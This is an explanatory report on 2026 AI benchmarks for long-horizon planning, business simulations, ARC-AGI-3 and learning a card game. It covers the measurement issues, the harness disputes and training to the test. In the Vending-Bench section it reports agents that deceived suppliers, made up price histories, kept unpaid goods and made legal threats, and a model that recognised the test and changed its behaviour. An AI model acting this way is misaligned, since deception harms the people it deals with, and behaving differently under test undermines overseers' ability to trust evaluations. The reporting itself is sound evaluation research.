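The models did worse when the work required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a long time horizon on tasks that a program can check and still do poorly on research that can't be checked automatically.

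Critics have questioned the use of human task time to measure AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks taking 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used a time supplied by an expert.

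Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about those times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR used better workers for its harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out.

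Others object to the choice of tasks and the pass mark. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% success is a low bar and weak evidence of reliability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people and for using unrealistic tasks. In METR's original tasks, agents didn't have to deal with other agents and seldom had to manage a limited resource. Organising a conference would require a lot of both.

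According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates from records of its own work that by October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's records and 9 minutes from Google's. Estimates that extend METR's trend with a general index of AI capability are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

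Part of that gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Naam notes that an expert in a field may need only a tenth of the time that METR's workers do, but that would still leave a three- to fourfold difference. OpenAI's figures also show that agents with a short 80% horizon can still complete some long tasks. If the risk of failure were constant over time, doubling a task's length would cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%, but the agents managed 35%. They seem to fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

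A time horizon is a better guide to long tasks than a quiz score, but it is still one number from one set of tasks. Two agents with the same eight-hour horizon can perform very differently on shorter and longer tasks. If success falls at the usual rate for one agent as tasks get longer (β = 1) and more gradually for the other (β = 0.5), the first has an 80% horizon of two hours and the second only 30 minutes. On 32-hour tasks, though, the second succeeds 33% of the time and the first 20%. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR's original set consists mostly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software could have a ten-minute horizon in organising conferences.

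## How models that answer well perform in long-running planning tests

A long task usually requires both knowledge and planning, so a failure doesn't show which of them the model lacked. One early, small-scale experiment separated the two by rewording a planning puzzle that had probably appeared in the models' training data, without changing its logic.

### A familiar puzzle in unfamiliar words

Blocksworld is a puzzle in *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues. The model is given a few blocks on a table, some of them stacked, and has to list the moves that turn one arrangement into another, moving one block at a time. Blocksworld is a standard example in AI textbooks, so a model might produce a plan partly from memory.

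In one renamed version, "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "hand empty" became "harmony". The rule that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block became a rule that there must be harmony before an attack. Another version used random names. The same moves solved each renamed puzzle and its original, so a conventional planning program would do equally well on both.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 puzzles with the ordinary names, 1 with the misleading names and none with the random ones. An updated version of the *PlanBench* paper reports slightly better results for GPT-4 on the renamed puzzles, with 26 of 600 solved with misleading names and 12 of 600 with random ones. Both papers conclude that the models were probably matching patterns, because changing the names should not affect reasoning.

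Since only the words changed, this is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on them. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had no ability to plan, because the usual meanings of "attack" and "feast" interfere with solving the puzzle. A person would probably also need longer to solve a puzzle in which attacks require harmony.

Thinking models did much better. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the same 600 puzzles with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random ones. These puzzles had at most five blocks, and o1-preview's score fell quickly on a harder set, even with ordinary names.

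By 2026, renaming made little difference to the best model tested. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks of eight types, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. In the updated results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with ordinary names and 231 with random strings. Renaming affected GPT-5 more, reducing its total from 205 to 152. Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

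Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight task types from their structure alone, even after they were renamed. Its success does not seem to have depended on recognising them, since its score fell no further on the other four. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved from 104 to 97 on the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the rest. It also used much more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens, so a higher limit might have recovered some of the loss.

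In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet (2026) likewise found that thinking models' Blocksworld plans stayed close to the shortest possible when the problems had no meaningful names. But the weakness still appears in some tests. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld, and the tested model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its moves were malformed or impossible.

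The 2023 conclusion therefore no longer holds for the strongest models, which can write long, valid plans for problems described in unfamiliar words. But these problems are still static, because the model never has to carry out its plan.

### A vending machine for a year

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, tests how agents handle a very long run of simple decisions as they manage a simulated vending machine. The agents' performance often got worse as the run went on. Backlund and Petersson describe agents that repeated themselves in loops, invented facts and made legal threats.

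The successor, Vending-Bench 2, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year, and scores it on the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page explains that a run takes many millions of tokens and that suppliers may cheat, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds. A typical failure is trusting suppliers too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before getting an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

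Scores on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* have risen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 just over $8,000. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with $15,515. The best agents can now run the simulated business for a year at a profit, which closes the gap that the first Vending-Bench revealed. They may still be far from the maximum, since Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. That estimate assumes a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, so it isn't a measure of what a person would earn.

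A newer model doesn't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, compared with $11,182 for the older Opus 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, came only 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, the model identified the run as a test and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps. It also placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

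Knowledge of the test may have lowered Fable 5.2's score by making the agent too cautious, whereas contamination normally raises scores. Nobody has shown how much it would earn without its suspicions, so its rank is weak evidence of how well it plans.

The score also depends on whether an agent is willing to act dishonestly to make money. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September post deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Its honesty may have cost it money, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because it also did worse on a test that Andon Labs lists under robotics.

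### Running a startup

Running a vending machine provides quick feedback, because a bad price reduces sales the next day. Feedback is slower in YC-Bench, the year-long startup simulation. About a third of clients are dishonest, and after an agent accepts a contract from one of them, the amount of work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own record of failures, and it sees only its last 20 turns, so it has to write their names in a notes file.

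He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each in April 2026. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished above the starting capital of $200,000, averaging more than $1 million. Of the 36 runs, 14 ended in bankruptcy, and He and colleagues attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to dishonest clients. Use of the notes file was the best predictor of success. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote almost nothing and went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

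A model could write good notes and still not follow them. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, along with a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four tasks without checking any of them. He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution, but the test's instructions, which include "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible", may have contributed. Employees who divide their time work more slowly on each task, so an agent that took this advice too literally would look like a bad planner.

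CEO-Bench is longer and more complicated. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and for 500 days it sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it must infer both from sales data and social media. Research spending may take weeks to bring in any revenue.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished above $1 million in their best run: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Models that failed typically could not keep growth, product quality and cash in balance. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through one run and finished it with $33,000. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were better than three of the weakest models at forecasting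 their cash four weeks ahead and at finding out which advertising worked.

A simple program with fixed prices earned $15.8 million, more than any model. The comparison favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it and reported the best one, while the models had three attempts and could not carry lessons from one to the next. The program's success shows that a high score on CEO-Bench doesn't require much replanning, since a good fixed strategy can outperform an agent that keeps revising its own.

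When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still lost money, so length alone doesn't explain the poor results. They take this as a sign that models also struggle with short-term goals, but 50 days may be too little time for early spending to pay off.

### Trips, shopping carts and broken tools

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can produce a finished plan, rather than manage something for a year. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. For a travel task, the agent searches databases of trains, hotels and restaurants and writes a minute-by-minute itinerary with a budget. For a shopping task, it has to find the single best cart, which may mean choosing a more expensive item to qualify for a coupon. The agent can make up to 400 tool calls per task, and each model did every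 task four times.

The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, got 44.6% of tasks completely right, compared with 4.5% with reasoning switched off. Zhang and colleagues studied 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it most often failed to make the parts of a plan fit together, for instance by scheduling two activities at the same time. The model also missed limits the user had not mentioned, such as a flight having only two seats left for a party of four.

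A low score on these tests can hide a lot of correct work. GPT-5.2 produced fully correct itineraries in only 35% of travel tasks, but its average score with partial credit was 85.8%. To count as fully correct, an itinerary has to pass all 21 common-sense checks. An agent that passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 21 in only 34% of itineraries. The strict score is a reasonable measure of usefulness, since a traveller can't follow an itinerary with two overlapping train journeys. It is less useful for judging how far a model is from planning well.

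*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than PlanBench, tests how agents cope when a plan stops working. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 software tools. An agent sees only the tools it searches for, needs at least five different tool calls to reach an answer, and has a limit of 100 turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, the highest of ten models, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.9%.

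Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the necessary tools with broken or misleading ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. Some of these tools returned an error message, while others silently returned nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna". The silent failures lowered scores the most. When only one route was left, GPT-5.4's score fell to around 30%, and when that route was the longest one, it fell to 11.4%.

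Most failed runs started well. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures on the unblocked tasks, the agent made some progress, then took a useless step and never made progress again. For 78% of the useless steps in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. Telling an agent to keep trying after a wrong answer improved most models' scores by less than five points, so stopping too early was not a major cause of these failures.

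DeepPlanning's published results cover models from 2025, those for YC-Bench and PlanBench-XL cover models from the first half of 2026, and those for CEO-Bench extend to July. These results can't show that Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would still fail in the same ways.

### The same models on static and long-running tests

The tasks of Corrêa and colleagues can serve as a static test to compare with the long-running tests. They measure how well a model writes plans, so the table shows whether that skill carries over to longer work, but not whether scientific knowledge does. A dash marks a missing result.

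| Model | Static planning tasks solved (of 360) | Same tasks with random names | DeepPlanning, fully correct | Other long-running tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | – | PlanBench-XL: 77.1%, first of 10 models. YC-Bench: bankrupt in 2 of 3 runs |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 23.2% | Vending-Bench 2: just under $5,500 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 31.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 17.0% | – |

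Gemini 2.5 Pro came last on both the static tasks and DeepPlanning. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 on the static tasks but trailed it on DeepPlanning. GPT-5's lead there came entirely from travel, where it got 18.9% of itineraries right and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.7%. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly ahead on shopping. GPT-5 may also have been helped by its high reasoning setting on DeepPlanning, since it ran at the default on the static tasks.

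Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the static tasks and PlanBench-XL, yet it was among the models that went bankrupt most often on YC-Bench. GPT-5.4 scored 25 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on PlanBench-XL but reached more than $1 million on YC-Bench. Rankings can also change between two business simulations. Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2, but its best run on CEO-Bench ended with $2.4 million, compared with $71,000 for Opus 4.7's best run. If all these tests measured a single planning ability, their rankings should agree more closely.

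The evidence about knowledge tests is less direct. He et al. write that frontier models with similar scores on standard benchmarks got very different results on YC-Bench, but they don't report the standard benchmark scores. The 12 models they tested also include small ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano, which probably score lower on standard benchmarks too.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that these two new models lead Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks. But Fable 5.2 was 12th on Vending-Bench 2. Hong also gave both models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. A model can therefore lead a broad ranking without being ready to replace an employee, though the index doesn't measure only static knowledge and an office task doesn't necessarily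 require a long plan.

### How reliable are the long-running tests?

Three runs are very few when a single run can end in a fortune or bankruptcy. A model with a 40% chance of going bankrupt in each run would survive all three about one time in five. GPT-5.6 Sol came second on CEO-Bench because Chen and colleagues ranked models by their best run, but it went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two. If those two runs count as zero, its average is about $3.8 million. All the runs also used the same random seed, so a model whose strategy happened to suit that simulated market would look better than it is.

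Vending-Bench 2 has five or six runs per model, and many of the differences between models are too small to mean much. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, with a margin of error of $2,094. Opus 5.5's apparent decline from Opus 5 is also smaller than that margin. PlanBench-XL is more precise because it has 327 tasks, which gives a standard error of less than three points.

A simulated market can reward behaviour that would fail in a real one. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and may give an agent a good deal in return for unrealistic promises. To avoid this, they used fixed formulas for nearly everything in CEO-Bench. But their formulas reduce a product to a single quality score, and the simulation leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance.

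The harness also strongly affects scores. When He and colleagues let agents see their last 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled, while GPT-5.4 did worse. On CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 earned less in Claude Code than in a minimal harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less in Codex, OpenAI's programming product. Both took fewer turns per simulated day there, perhaps because the built-in instructions are written for software work. PlanBench-XL limited output to 8,192 tokens, an eighth of what Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used on one static task, so it may underrate models that reason at length.

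### Low scores and planning ability

A low score on one of these simulations is fairly good evidence against a claim like the company's, that its model is ready to run projects alone. Running a project requires planning, note-taking, arithmetic, bargaining and sensible suspicion, and a serious weakness in any of them can ruin it. Because any of these weaknesses could produce a low score, the score is much weaker evidence about planning in particular. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

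Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than a competition-winning program, so its bankruptcies on YC-Bench probably don't come from a general inability to work out a sequence of steps. It more likely went bankrupt because it kept almost no notes and forgot which clients had cheated it. Sonnet 4.6 had a workable rule but didn't follow it. In both cases, a better memory system or a check before each contract might have helped more than training in planning.

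An evaluator could find out by giving a failing agent the written rules of the rule-based program in CEO-Bench and running the simulation again. If the agent then earned about $15 million, it had probably lacked a good plan. If it still went bankrupt, it must have had trouble carrying one out.

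## How models learn an unfamiliar environment

The business simulations give the agent a goal and a list of the actions it can take. Sometimes a model has to work out both for itself. The best-known test of this is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit, usually called ARC Prize.

### A game without instructions

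The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. A model's instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They don't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning.

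In an invented game of this type, the screen shows a blue square, a grey wall and two orange rings. The player presses a key, the square moves left and one ring shrinks. After a few more presses, the player guesses that the shrinking ring shows how many moves are left. The player then steers the square into the other ring, which ends the level. In the next level, a wall blocks the way, and the player discovers that clicking on the wall rotates it. Real games have at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

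ARC Prize tried to design its games so that prior knowledge would not help. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They assume only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. Random play should almost never succeed, except on the easy first levels.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for its competition. It made the public games easier on purpose, so a score on them isn't comparable with a score on the semi-private games.

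### Working out a score

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle person as the baseline. The model's score for the level is

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If the model takes 20, the score is 25%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so reasoning for a long time before a move doesn't lower the score.

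Accounts of the maximum level score differ because ARC Prize changed the rules. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline came from the second-best player and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize found that one lucky human run could make the baseline unreasonably strict, and that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. It therefore switched to the median player and raised the maximum to 115%. The technical report's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, which sets out the current rules, caps each level at 115%. A model that took 9 actions against a baseline of 10 would score 123% by the formula but 115% under the current rules.

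Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the levels have weights from 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A model that completes only the first five levels can get at most 15/21 of the game's points, or 71%, however efficiently it plays. The total score is the average over all games and can't exceed 100%.

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize gave each candidate game to about ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them solved. The claim that humans can solve every game therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved another, bp35.

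OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts reliable human performance above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

A score of 100% is a demanding standard because the human baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. The forum post *momom2's shortform* argues that ARC Prize chose this measure to guarantee high human scores and punish anything below them. But harsh scoring can't explain scores below 1%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it completes is worth at least (1/5)², or 4%. A model that scores below 1% overall must have failed to complete most levels.

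### The launch scores and the static scores

In the technical report, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model would average 0.5% across ten games if it completed only the first level of one six-level game, as efficiently as the baseline.

The leading models were meanwhile scoring near the top of static knowledge tests. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Updates Frontier Benchmarks After Latest Model Releases* reports that in April 2026 they clustered above 89% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that includes science questions. That figure is for the leading group, not each of the four models, but a few points either way would hardly change the gap between 89% and 0.5%.

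A science quiz and a game differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show what the models lacked. ARC Prize's older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are closer to the games. They also use coloured grids and are designed not to require outside knowledge, but they are static. The model sees a few examples of one grid turning into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It could find a rule from examples it was given, but it did badly when it had to act to get the evidence.

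ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes one such failure from a recorded game. Opus 4.8 completed three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth. It went through five theories of how the game worked, each contradicting the others, and kept repeating identical clicks.

### A handmade harness

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A team from Duke University built one that let the model run Python code to search its earlier moves. On a variant of a game called tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

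ARC Prize concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough and that a harness designed for known games doesn't help with unfamiliar ones. The first conclusion is well supported, because a model that couldn't read the grid could hardly have scored 97.1%.

The second is less certain. The Decoder describes tr87 as a known game, but the technical report doesn't list tr87 or bp35 among the harness's three target games. If the Duke team had not seen tr87, its harness worked on one new game and failed on another. Difficulty may also have contributed to the failure, since half of the people who tried tr87 solved it, compared with one in seven for bp35. Two games are too few to tell whether familiarity or difficulty explains the different results.

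The 97.1% result was also an early sign that memory mattered, because the harness mainly added a better way for the model to use its own history.

### From 7.8% to 100%

Scores rose quickly from July onwards. The table separates the sets of games and the harnesses, which news reports often mixed up.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
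| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
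| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 79% |

The 70.3% and 79% scores come from two November newsletters by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, so that score probably comes from a setup adapted to Anthropic's models. Fable 5.2 therefore leads GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness, but its best listed score is slightly lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

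OpenAI explained its July result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids, and on a long level a model no longer had the results of its first moves.

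OpenAI changed both settings. With retained reasoning, the model keeps its earlier thoughts from one action to the next. With compaction, the system replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. Together, these changes raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. They also reduced the model's output to about a sixth of its previous length, since the model no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move.

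These results do not establish that GPT-5.6 Sol, at 38.3%, was better than Opus 5, at 30.2%, because OpenAI's figure for Sol is for the easier public games. In the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 0.59 times its public score. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would get about 22% on the semi-private games. This is a rough estimate, because the ratio could well change as scores rise.

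### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize wanted to measure the model, not the human effort that goes into a harness. It argues in its technical report that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special help with each new task, since ordinary people at the test centre solve the games without any. OpenAI replied that every test measures a model together with its settings, and that the fairest settings are the ones its customers use in ChatGPT and Codex.

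The two positions turned out to be fairly close. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies makes comparison harder, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

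ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both. Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best Standard run.

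Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin also criticises the widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, two scores from different harnesses.

That criticism is right, but the title overstates it. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in less than two months. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier games, while Astra reached 99.9% on the harder ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model. The adapter removed most of the remaining gap, so the Standard score understates what Astra can do with retained reasoning.

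According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules as short logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Its low action count is good evidence that it was working out the rules, because a program that only tried moves at random would need far more actions than a person.

### Better learning, or more practice with such games?

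The format of ARC-AGI-3 was public by the time Anthropic developed Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles, rewarding it for exploring and discovering rules. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained the model on the test games, and the company has not explained the gain.

One way to check is to test the models on other games that the company can't have seen. Witness is a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, even though it was far ahead of Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that part of the July gain was specific to games like ARC Prize's. But this is one comparison on one other benchmark, and it doesn't include the September and November models.

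ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its static tests. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the test's usual number-to-colour mapping, which the instructions never mentioned. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train on the correct solutions. The semi-private games differ substantially from the public ones to make this harder.

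A score can still be informative after practice. As with Cronbach and Meehl's coached pupils, its meaning depends on whether the practice also helps elsewhere, such as in learning unfamiliar software. If it helps only with puzzle games, a score of 100% is still evidence of an impressive but much narrower skill.

### A game that takes hours

People who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game typically needed about eight minutes. Learning a job takes much longer. Epoch AI tests something closer to that with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. An agent gets the rulebook but has to discover which strategies work and what the 21 objectives that earn points are. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. In the current version of the test, the agent plays ten times, can keep notes, and knows that only the last two playthroughs count.

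The player's deck of cards serves as health, time and resources at once. Threats cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost an average of 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models therefore had only about half as many rounds per day as the expert to pursue objectives.

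The models didn't improve over 30 playthroughs. They also tried few decks, although the choice of deck could double the highest possible score. A strategy guide by an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggests that a lack of knowledge wasn't the whole problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Newer models had scored better than older ones even then, but they were already better in the first playthrough. A rising score on this game is therefore not enough to show that models are learning from practice. Epoch AI later added a comparison that separates the two:

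learning score = best of the last two playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

A model that completes 12 objectives both with and without practice is a better player than one that improves from 4 to 9 with practice, but only the second has learned. The learning score measures this improvement. In July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning score of 5 objectives in one setting, and other leading models scored between 2 and 3.

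GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped for a different reason. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* researcher page, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not the discovery of one trick. The ban is reasonable, but finding the trick was also an achievement, since earlier models had used the card without realising its potential and the best human participant relied on it too.

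For that comparison, Epoch AI had paid 15 people to learn the game for up to 60 hours each, though two dropped out early. It now reports that leading models on average do better than the median participant and occasionally match the best. The participants' experience with such games varied widely, so these results don't mean the models usually play like experts.

Memory settings also affected scores. When the system summarised the history after 250,000 tokens instead of waiting until the model's memory was nearly full, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, concluded that it "may measure continual learning" but that its setup probably held the models back. Epoch AI agreed that better support could produce more learning, but refused to make agents reorganise their notes because it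 considers keeping good notes part of the ability being tested.

The day after Epoch AI's July report, ByteDance's AI brand Doubao (2026) published results that seem to contradict it but are compatible with it. Doubao's benchmark, EdgeBench, gives agents 12 hours or more on each of 134 tasks, with feedback as they work, and their scores rose over time. But the published curves, like AISI's, plot the best result so far, so they tend to rise with repeated attempts even if an agent learns nothing. An agent with a fixed 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. EdgeBench's feedback may also be easier to learn from than the feedback in a card game where a bad choice of deck lowers the score hours later. Epoch AI's comparison with unpractised runs is the better test of whether practice helped.

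### Similar static scores, different learning

By autumn, the gap between static puzzles and unfamiliar games had closed for the strongest models but not for all of them. These pairs from ARC Prize's results have similar scores on the two static tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (static) | ARC-AGI-2 (static) | ARC-AGI-3 (interactive) |
|---|---|---|---|
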